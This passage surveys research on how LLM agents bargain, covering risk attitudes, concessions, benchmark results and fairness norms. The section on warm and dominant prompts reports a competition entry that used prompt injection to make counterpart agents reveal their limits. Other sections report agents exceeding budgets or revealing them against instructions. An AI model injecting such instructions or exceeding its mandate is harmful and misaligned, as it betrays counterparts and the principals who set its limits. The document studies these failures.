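None of these tests puts the model in a negotiation, where the other side reacts to what the agent does. In a price list, the chance of ending up with nothing is given in the question, but an agent that holds out for better terms has to estimate that chance from the counterpart's behavior and may misjudge it. A model may also make concessions to be agreeable, or refuse an offer it considers unfair, whatever its attitude to gambles.

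The kind of gamble used in the test also matters. Portfolio menus measure attitudes to terms risk, since every option is an investment with an uncertain return. Price lists that include getting nothing as a possible outcome are more relevant to bargaining, given Rausser and Simon's theorem.

If models bargained the way they answer the large price lists, caution would reduce their share only modestly. Their average score was −0.32, which is what a person with constant relative risk aversion of about *r* = 0.16 would score if they owned nothing else. Under Nash's rule, a side with that utility function gets about 46 of 100 units against a risk-neutral counterpart, and even the most cautious of the 29 models would get about 41. If a model does much worse than this in practice, its attitude to gambles is probably not the main reason.

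Fish and colleagues also phrased their price lists as requests for advice. An adviser leaves the final choice to the user, but a delegate's acceptance or refusal can be final, so a model might be more careful in one role than in the other. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and their training data almost certainly included the standard questionnaires.

Tests of a model's preferences may not predict how it behaves. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used 15 standard tests to measure how much models cared about other players, inequality and the environment. The results didn't consistently predict how the models played three games in which private and common interests conflict. Behavior in one game was a better guide to behavior in the others. The tests didn't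 cover attitudes to risk or bargaining, but there too, a trial negotiation is probably better evidence than any questionnaire.

The closest parallel to breakdown risk in this research is the risk a seller takes when setting a reserve price in an auction. A higher reserve price brings in more if the item sells, but makes a sale less likely. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compared the reserve prices that models set by default with those they set when told to be risk-averse or risk-seeking. The default prices closely matched the risk-averse ones, while telling the models to seek risk raised their prices. This suggests that the models were already cautious by default, though the result would be the same if they had ignored the instruction to be cautious.

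### Screening candidate models

A buyer can use these methods to narrow down a list of models before trying any of them in a negotiation:

1. Check basic competence with questions that have right answers, such as which of two gambles has the higher average. Fish and colleagues excluded models that got fewer than 95% right.
2. Write price lists about the principal's own deals. Each row should offer a choice between a sure offer and a better one that comes with a stated chance of no deal. Use realistic stakes, and tell the model that it is acting for a client, not advising one.
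3. Ask about each row ten times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and use at least three wordings. For a list of 20 rows, that makes 600 answers. Include every language the agent will work in, because Song and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models imitated survey respondents less accurately in Chinese than in English, even for respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing.
4. Find the certainty equivalent for each wording. Drop models that switch back and forth between the gamble and the sure offer. If rewording moves a model's certainty equivalent by more than the gap between the candidates, don't use the results to rank it.
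5. Add a clearly worse third option to the rows near the switching point, and see whether the model's choice between the original two changes.
6. Repeat the lists with instructions to be cautious and to be bold. A model that responds predictably may be a better candidate than one whose default happens to suit the principal. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), one line with a coin-toss example was enough to make Claude overbid in an auction where bidding the item's true value is the best strategy whatever one's attitude to risk.
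7. Try the remaining models in simulated negotiations, and repeat the screening whenever the developer updates the model.

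## Checking how AI agents bargain by default

Some language models give away much more when they bargain than their choices between gambles would predict. If an agent takes 40 units when it could have held out for 60, there are at least three possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

An agent may give way because it is *cautious* and finds the risk of losing the deal too high, even though it understands that holding out would probably bring more. It may lack *skill* and misjudge the risk or the value of the offer. Or it may be *agreeable* and give way because the counterpart asked or the conversation was friendly. A bolder utility function in the mandate would help with excessive caution but do little for an agent that can't work out what a contract is worth.

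Experiments can partly separate these causes. Caution never leads an agent to accept a deal that is certain to be worse than no deal, and it stops mattering once the agent knows what the counterpart will accept. Poor skill makes an agent concede too much in some cases and too little in others, and these mistakes usually become rarer as models improve. An agreeable agent responds to the counterpart's wishes or tone even when these don't affect the risk that talks will break down.

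### Similar totals from different conduct

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colors. Each player could propose three swaps, which the other two accepted or declined.

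The researchers then repeated the games, from the same starting positions, with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents, which were programs written for this game, ruled out any private values that the other players' decisions contradicted. They proposed whichever swap had the highest average gain, so they were risk-neutral. The table gives the results for the games with three colors.

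| Players | Share of the possible total gain | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o reached almost the same total, though people mostly offered about one chip for each chip they asked for, while GPT-4o gave nearly two. This generosity didn't reduce the total because the chips went to another player in the same group. GPT-4o would probably have done much worse against Bayesian agents, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups.

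They suggest three causes for the models' generosity. Training on cooperative conversations may reward avoiding friction, the models may be passive and risk-averse when they get no feedback on results, and they may have learned to dislike unequal outcomes. The experiment can't separate these causes, but caution clearly doesn't explain everything. With two colors, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents when its offers were accepted, so making no offer would have been safer and more profitable. Its prompt had told it to propose only profitable swaps.

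Two smaller models released later, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, seemed timid in a different way. About 90% of their offers were one chip for one chip, so they could not gain or lose much from any trade. Poor skill explains this better than sensible caution does. Each chip had a fixed value to each player, so anyone who gained from swapping one for one would gain ten times as much from swapping ten for ten. The larger offer was no more likely to fail, as long as both players had the chips.

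### Delay and division in supply contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain to what bargaining theory predicts. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to each side by a percentage that both know.

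In the main experiment, each model played both sides of 240 negotiations. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, so after counting delay they kept only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium. The researchers treat that loss as a stress test, because a round between two programs takes only seconds.

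The most capable models took the longest to settle, whereas cautious or agreeable agents would be expected to settle early. Some of this delay was profitable. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as a seller facing the weaker GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680 and settled almost half a round sooner. Other delays came from a lack of skill. A seller who moves first should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. Instead, the models opened with about 60 units, halfway between the two demand levels, and then had to haggle.

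The split of the surplus depended heavily on the model and which side it played. The next table shows each company's strongest model in the study.

| Model | Buyer's share when the model plays both sides | Share it gets as buyer against the other two | Share it gets as seller against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

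Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was a reasonably good buyer but a very weak seller. Risk aversion or general agreeableness alone should have made it weak in both roles. As a seller, it tended to add a margin to its costs and respond passively to the buyer's offers, whereas Gemini opened by claiming more than 80% of the surplus. Upgrading to a stronger model helped in Anthropic's market, where everyone used Claude, but general capability predicts bargaining results less reliably when the counterpart's model comes from another company.

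All nine models also divided the surplus more equally than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% instead of the predicted 13% or so. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer got 71% instead of 91%. Equal caution on both sides should largely cancel out, so the models were probably following a fairness norm or failing to exploit the other side's impatience.

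The researchers tested three things that a principal can configure:

- **Messages.** When agents could exchange only numbers, agreement fell slightly, to 96.4%. The buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini, while two Gemini models shifted toward the seller. Most models' shares hardly changed, so their bargaining habits don't depend on conversation alone.
- **The cost of delay.** Removing it from the prompt lengthened talks from 3.4 rounds to 4.0 without changing how much surplus the agents captured.
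- **Patience.** A principal can tell the agent to act as if delay costs more or less than it really does. When a round of delay really cost 10%, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave the true figure, but five did better as buyers if it made them less patient. When the real cost was 30%, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt said 10%.

All the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation in how the agents divided the surplus, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Setting an agent's patience is also a form of strategic delegation. Here, both agents' prompts stated both sides' patience as fact, so neither agent had reason to doubt it.

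### Why deal rate rewards conceding

An agent can close almost every deal by offering its own reservation value immediately, but its principal then gains nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, therefore separate the two parts of an agent's result:

share of surplus overall = deal rate × share of surplus in completed deals.

Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, puts each agent through the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart. The counterpart has a hidden reservation value, level of urgency and bargaining style, and follows fixed formulas. A language model writes its messages but does not influence its prices. In a third of the negotiations, no price is acceptable to both sides. The table covers the other two-thirds.

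| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

The fixed rule is a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It ties with ByteDance's Doubao for the highest deal rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

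Doubao's deal rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than Claude's, but its average share of the surplus in each deal is 17.6 points lower. If every deal is treated as average, a principal with constant relative risk aversion would prefer Doubao only if *r* were above about 0.98. Under Nash's rule, someone that cautious would get about 2 of 100 units from a risk-neutral counterpart. The models' answers on the large price lists implied an *r* of only about 0.16. Doubao therefore either greatly overestimated the risk of holding out or conceded for some other reason.

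Holding out was unusually safe for Doubao in this simulation because the simulated counterpart walks away only late in the talks, and only over an offer beyond its own limit. A person might also leave over an offer that is within their limit but insulting, and the agents had no information showing that this counterpart wouldn't.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents extra information to find out what was limiting their results. One version gave the agent correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden characteristics, and another gave it the true values. Even when GPT-4o-mini knew the true values, 98% of the gap between its results and those of a computed reference strategy remained. The cause looks like poor skill rather than caution or agreeableness, because caution should matter much less once the agent knows the counterpart's limit, and an agreeable agent would not miss half of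 the possible deals.

Claude Opus 4.7 hardly benefited from knowing the probabilities, but it beat the reference strategy when it knew the true values. Knowing the other side's limit helps any bargainer, but a strongly agreeable agent would still have given away some of that advantage. Claude's usual shortfall therefore seems to come from either caution under uncertainty or poor use of probabilities.

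The models' reactions to tone are better evidence of agreeableness. All 13 did worse when the counterpart's messages carried accurate hints about its style than when the messages were neutral, though such hints should help a skilled negotiator. Zhang and colleagues report that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behavior erratic. The loss was up to 6 percentage points of the surplus, though for four models it could have been chance. The loss shrank when the agents bargained over real Amazon products with a reference price, which suggests that giving an agent an outside benchmark makes it less sensitive to tone.

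### Knowing what the counterpart wants

When a negotiation covers several issues, agents have more ways to gain from understanding each other. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this at the software company Salesforce. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, color and warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each agent's score was 0 for the worst terms it could accept and 1 for its ideal deal.

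| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer but brought the seller no visible benefit, even though the information should have been valuable. The seller's score fell and more talks failed, but with 100 trials per row, either change could be due to chance.

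The agents had understood the information, since in their written reasoning they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks. But when they conceded something the other side wanted, they rarely gained anything they wanted in the same offer. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

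This habit isn't caution, because an offer can ask for something in return without being less attractive overall. Sellers moved their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted, but buyers moved theirs away from what they thought the seller wanted, so it isn't uniform agreeableness either. Qwen3-Max was also much weaker as a seller in the supply-chain experiment, so the habit may be common to Alibaba's models. They may have learned to act like a salesperson eager to please the customer, but neither experiment tested this.

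Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making each agent state what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. When both agents knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and didn't make the deals more efficient. Each exchange looked reasonable on its own, but the agents didn't connect the exchanges. An instruction to "always ask for something in return" may therefore help less than a principal hopes.

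### Overspending and breached limits

Accepting a deal beyond a stated limit is the clearest sign that something other than caution is influencing an agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Buyers' budgets ranged from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above retail price. The prompts told buyers to reject anything over budget and sellers to reject anything below cost.

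As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3% of the time. Stronger models overspent less often, but o3 still did so 2.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 1.7%. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a price below cost 7.9% of the time. These breaches were most common when the budget was too low for any acceptable deal and the agent most needed to be able to walk away.

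Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more money, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst average discounts. The agents may have treated the budget as what the product was worth to the buyer. Suppose an item costs the seller 80 and has a retail price of 100. If two risk-neutral sides split the gains equally, a buyer who values it at 90 pays 85, and one who values it at 120 pays 100. If the 120 is only the balance in the buyer's account, the agent has given up the discount needlessly. Part of this problem is therefore the mandate, which should state the buyer's reservation value rather than their budget.

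Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then raised the price to match, and the buyer accepted. Caution can't explain this, because the buyer already knew the retail price.

Newer models breach their limits much less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, yet 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's still produced one. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier of newer models and zero for the three strongest when each played against itself, but Qwen3-Max produced three loss-making contracts in 480 sales to other companies' models. In most loss-making cases overall, the buyer had overestimated its revenue, which is a problem of skill.

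The TERMS-Bench results are similar. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed no serious violations, which include prices beyond the agent's own limit and invalid moves. Qwen3.6-Plus committed one in 2.1% of negotiations, Grok 4.20 in 1.5% and GLM-5.1 in 1.3%. Very few of these violations led to a bad deal. In the 600 negotiations where no acceptable price existed, only Qwen3.6-Plus made a deal, and only once. All these models date from before June 2026. A firm with thousands of suppliers should still have ordinary software check every price against the limit, which is easy to do and doesn't depend on the model.

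An agent can be both too timid and too reckless, so a single label can mislead. In a version of TERMS-Bench where agents run a small trading business, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, yet lost money on 33% of the deals it made. No change to its risk attitude would fix both problems.

### Warm and dominant prompts

The experiments so far mostly used plain prompts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on an MIT-led competition in which 278 people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations with each other over the price of a table, the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and *dominance* (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

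Warm agents gained more on average, but only because they reached more deals. Among completed deals in the job and rental negotiations, they earned less than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their talks failed more often. A prompt that doesn't mention risk can therefore make an agent accept worse terms to lower the risk of breakdown, as a cautious agent would. A principal who chooses a friendly tone to be polite may unintentionally choose a risk attitude too.

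The competition didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. Its results also may not carry over to newer models. In 2025, warmth helped by preventing failed talks, but most models in TERMS-Bench already close more than 97% of possible deals without it. If their counterparts are equally willing to agree, more warmth would mainly get them worse terms.

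Two entries did well for reasons that have little to do with tone. One used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in its messages for the other side's model to follow. This got its counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer. The entry was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its counterparts were, which would matter if they had to deal with each other again. Many agents gave up their secrets on request, which is a more serious form of agreeableness than accepting a bad price.

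The other entry instructed its agent to analyze both sides' goals, limits and likely strategies before the talks, and to keep that analysis private. This agent earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied. It planned the whole negotiation in advance, whereas the trade plans that failed at Salesforce covered one offer at a time, which may explain the different results. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test planning separately from the rest of the prompt, so the agent's success is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that planning helps.

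### Findings that recur and findings about older models

The worst results come mostly from older or smaller models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave chips away, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B overspent, and GPT-4o-mini missed half of its possible deals and accepted bad ones. Most of these failures come from poor skill, and using a better model largely fixes them.

Other habits appear in both old and new models. In the supply-chain experiment, both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro tended to favor equal division. Strong models were no less sensitive to the counterpart's tone than weak ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall result in TERMS-Bench, was among the most affected. Recent models also reach a deal in nearly every negotiation but get very different terms, so a buyer can't infer the quality of a model's terms from its agreement rate. The differences between buying and selling probably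 persist too, but they vary so much by developer that a firm needs to test the model it plans to use in the role it will play.

There is little evidence of caution in the strict sense. The best candidate is that strong models struggle when they don't know the counterpart's limit, but that could equally be a mistake about probabilities. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to tell agents the chance that talks will end after each refusal and vary that chance, which none of these six did.

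## Choosing a fairness norm for the agent

Many language models tend toward equal division even without instructions to do so, so an agent may have a fairness norm even if its designer didn't specify one. Such a norm limits what the agent demands when it could get more, and makes it refuse some offers that would be better for its principal than no deal. A principal may well want only one of these effects.

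### The refusal point

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a formula with a separate term for each job. If one side gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the first side's utility is

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where "max" means that a difference counts only if it is positive. The weight *α* measures envy, the dislike of getting less than the other side, and *β* measures guilt at getting more.

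Take 100 units to divide, with nothing for either side if the talks fail, and an agent with an envy weight of 1. An offer of *x* units below half leaves the agent 100 − 2*x* behind, so its utility is

*x* − (100 − 2*x*) = 3*x* − 100.

If the two sides reach no deal, both get nothing and there is nothing to envy, so the agent's utility is zero. The agent therefore refuses any offer that would give it negative utility, which with an envy weight of 1 means any offer below 33.3. The threshold is 25 with a weight of ½ and 40 with a weight of 2, and it stays below 50 however large the weight.

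The guilt term is cruder. Each unit the agent takes beyond half widens the gap between the two shares by two units, so a guilt weight below ½ doesn't restrain it at all, and a weight above ½ makes it stop at an equal split. A designer who wants the agent to stop at 60 should write that limit into the mandate.

A refusal point can protect a principal whose delegate concedes too easily. In Noh and Chang's *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024), copies of GPT-4-turbo with different assigned personalities split $100. When they reached a deal, a disagreeable agent that made the first offer got $67 on average from a highly agreeable one. A counterpart can offer 5 units out of 100 to a delegate it knows will accept anything, but has to offer 33.3 to one it knows has an envy weight of 1.

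This works only if the counterpart learns the refusal point in time to improve its offer. If the counterpart instead makes a single final offer, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 whoever it faces, a delegate that accepts everything gets 25 units on average, and one that refuses anything below 33.3 gets 13.9. In Noh and Chang's experiment, 130 games over several goods reached the last round, and 64 of them ended with an agent refusing the final offer and both sides getting nothing. Those agents used GPT-4-turbo, an old model, and newer ones fail to agree much less often.

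The danger grows when breakdown is worse than getting nothing. If each side would lose 60 units when talks fail, the agent with an envy weight of 1 should compare 3*x* − 100 with −60, and so accept anything above 13.3. But a designer might have calculated the refusal point for talks where breakdown leaves each side with nothing, and written "refuse anything below 33.3" into the mandate. That agent would turn down 30 units and lose 60, leaving its principal 90 units worse off. Even with a recalculated refusal point, an agent with an envy weight of 4 would refuse 37 units and lose 60.

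In disputes where breakdown would be a disaster, it is safer to have the delegate accept, as a last resort, any deal that is better than none, even if it is unfair. The mandate can still limit what the delegate demands, which makes breakdown less likely.

### Equal split, equal gains and the Nash solution

"Fair" can mean different things even when both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose two risk-neutral sides have 100 units to divide. If the talks fail, the first side gets nothing and the second gets 20 from another deal. An *equal split* gives each side 50. An *equal-gains split* gives each side what it would get if the talks failed plus half of the 80-unit surplus, so the first side gets 40 and the second gets 60.

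| Norm | First side (0 without a deal) | Second side (20 without a deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |
| Equal gains | 40 | 60 |
| Nash solution, both sides risk-neutral | 40 | 60 |
| Nash solution, first side with square-root utility | 26.7 | 73.3 |

An equal split is easy to check because nobody needs to know what either side would get elsewhere. But it leaves one side worse off if that side's alternative is worth more than half. If two sides are dividing 100, and without a deal one would get 60 and the other nothing, the first would be worse off accepting 50, even though a deal could still gain them 40 in total.

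Equal gains handles that case and would give the second side 80, but it lets each side get more by exaggerating its alternative. If the second side's alternative were worth 20 and it convinced the other side that it was worth 40, it would get 70 instead of 60. The norm also requires both sides to measure their gains in the same unit, which is reasonable for a supply contract but not for a dispute over a holy site.

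The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. It doesn't require measuring both sides' utility in a common unit. It reasonably predicts how bargaining will turn out, but it is harder to defend as a fairness norm because it gives less to whoever is more afraid of losing the deal. It can also leave one side worse off when the available deals improve, which can't happen under a rule that gives both sides equal gains.

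Both norms in this example are defensible, and each side can pick the one that favors it. The first side then claims 50 and the second 60, which adds up to 110. If neither delegate concedes, the two sides lose a surplus of 80 because of a disagreement over 10.

### When each side brings its own norm

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They consider companies that have different ideas of a good outcome, train their negotiating systems separately, and discover the difference only when the systems meet. In their simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

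| Outcome | First player | Second player | What recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | Highest total |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | Best result for the worse-off player |
| Both follow the same coin toss | 3 on average | 1.5 on average | Highest product |
| Different choices | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The three principles in the last column are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names changes nothing. Impartiality excludes some demands, though it doesn't settle the choice here. If the players could have either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial principle would recommend the second outcome, and a player who insisted on it would just be greedy.

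Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents on four games. In two of them, cooperation had one obvious meaning, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and agents that had trained separately generally still cooperated when they met. The other two games were bargaining problems like the one above. In those games, agents did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same principle and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. In one game, some agents also mistook the other side's principle for cheating and punished it.

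The proposed remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which has a list of acceptable norms instead of one. When the other side doesn't cooperate as expected, the agent first checks whether the other side is following a different norm on the list. If so, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behavior that fits no norm on the list. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common, and results improved even when only one agent was flexible.

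Flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either of two norms will follow the other side's favorite if the other side accepts nothing else. In the earlier example, a flexible delegate for the first side would get 40 units from a rigid counterpart, while a rigid delegate would get nothing. Suppose that two flexible agents settle on each norm half the time. Against a flexible counterpart, a flexible delegate then averages 45 units, while a rigid one gets 50. Under these assumptions, insisting on an equal split is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a rigid counterpart is below 11% for a risk-neutral principal, or below about 6% for the square-root principal. A flexible delegate gives up little here because the two norms are only 10 units apart.

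A list also limits exploitation, since the agent doesn't have to accept whatever the other side calls fair. But it can't resolve every dispute. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows what the other side wants, but the pricing agents in Xie's model disagreed about what the goods were worth, so they ruled out every price even though their norms were identical.

### People who bargain through machines

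A designer could ask the principal which norm to follow instead of guessing, but people give different answers when they decide in advance. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), participants either bargained directly or programmed a simple agent to follow their choices exactly.

| Result | Bargaining directly | Through a programmed agent |
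|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 lottery tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Acceptance of an offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20 | 62% | 39% |
| Deals with a counterpart who conceded very little | 44% | 23% |

(The first two rows combine the ultimatum game with a version in which a refusal costs only the person who refuses.)

The fairness norm had a stronger effect when people used an agent. They offered more and refused more offers. In the last row, 96 people were selling mobile phones to a scripted buyer whose best offer was worth 140 of a possible 760 points to them. Sellers who failed to agree got no lottery tickets. The programmed agents mostly refused to settle and got nothing.

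The machine itself doesn't seem to cause this. In another experiment by de Melo and colleagues, people who wrote down their responses ahead of time, with no agent involved, accepted 46% of the poor offers. Programmed agents accepted 45%, and people bargaining directly accepted 60%. The researchers suggest that having to plan for every possible offer leads people to think in general rules. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that, in a study with 1,225 volunteers, programming autonomous vehicles in advance also made people more cooperative. But de Melo and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which people made their agents more demanding.

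Someone filling in a form may refuse 3 tickets on principle and then regret it when the offer arrives, and it isn't obvious which response shows what they really want. An interview about fairness should therefore ask about concrete offers and tell the principal what they would lose by refusing. If the stakes are high, the agent should check with the principal again before it refuses.

Fairness also seems to have helped groups that act through agents. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six people each started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund didn't reach 120, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. An equal share was 20 units, half of each person's money, but anyone could pay less and hope the others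 would make up the difference.

Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 20 of the 23 groups that chose or customized an agent at the start and could not change it afterward. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent keeps people from abandoning a cooperative plan when others seem to be letting them down. But with so few groups, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more among people who delegated, and most of them said they would rather play for themselves next time.

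*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, reported less encouraging results. In this study, 460 people played in groups of four, and the chance of losing everything was lowered to 50%. People who programmed agents contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But when players could choose among five contribution levels instead of three, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, and significantly fewer of the groups with agents did. The agents couldn't be corrected during a game, so some groups contributed more than they needed to and others fell short. A mandate to contribute fairly therefore needs to include a way to adjust contributions when the group's total is too high or too low.

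### People who bargain against machines

How fair a delegate should be also depends on how people treat it. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The two sides could make up to three offers in turn, and each delay shrank the payoffs. In one version, the AI's earnings could become part of another participant's pay.

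| Counterpart | Average opening offer from people | Share of AI's or person's opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose earnings may reach a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less, and the possibility of a human benefiting from its earnings didn't change the average offer. It only made people more willing to accept the AI's low offers, nearly all of which were 40. But Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so some may have accepted to protect their own money rather than someone else's.

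A much larger experiment suggests that having a human behind the AI doesn't help much. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, where any two could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen labeled some as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from smaller shares of the deals they joined. They got less even in deals that all three players accepted.

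Some groups read that the AI players were acting for a human. The gap was £0.148 a round in those groups and £0.160 in the groups where the AI supposedly acted for itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Godazgar and colleagues can't rule out a modest benefit from the description, but a principal shouldn't count on it. The "AI" players were also really people labeled as AI, and a real AI agent might do better or worse.

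If counterparts already offer less to an AI delegate, making the delegate more generous could add to its principal's losses. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how 1,152 people responded to AI agents of different characters. Players could exchange messages before a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated with a "fair" agent about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with both a selfish agent and one that always cooperated.

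The fair agent weighed both sides' interests but gave its own slightly more weight, and it sometimes broke its promises. Wang and colleagues found that humans cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises. This is poor evidence for designing a dishonest delegate, because the three agents also differed in many other ways, including how they talked. The finding that unconditional kindness isn't reciprocated is more useful. A delegate can open with a fair proposal, but it needs to be able to respond when the other side takes advantage.

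### A neutral AI instead of fair-minded delegates

Another approach is to let each delegate, or each person, bargain for their own side and have a separate AI look after both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. Once a pair had a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence. It then proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

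A buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed and neither side can change it without the other's consent, the buyer can admit to the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as payment dates, the transfer of the domain and who would pay the fees. Few pairs had thought of these themselves. On a seven-point scale, people with the neutral AI rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.90 for pairs who kept their first deal. Yang and Nyarko contrast this with an older system that offered computed improvements but made people reopen the talks to get them. Under that system, only 21 of 163 pairs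 with an inefficient deal improved it.

The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the interviewer's attention or from hearing the new deal called a "win-win". Participants also rated terms in a fictional sale, so nobody knows whether the new terms would have been worth anything in practice.

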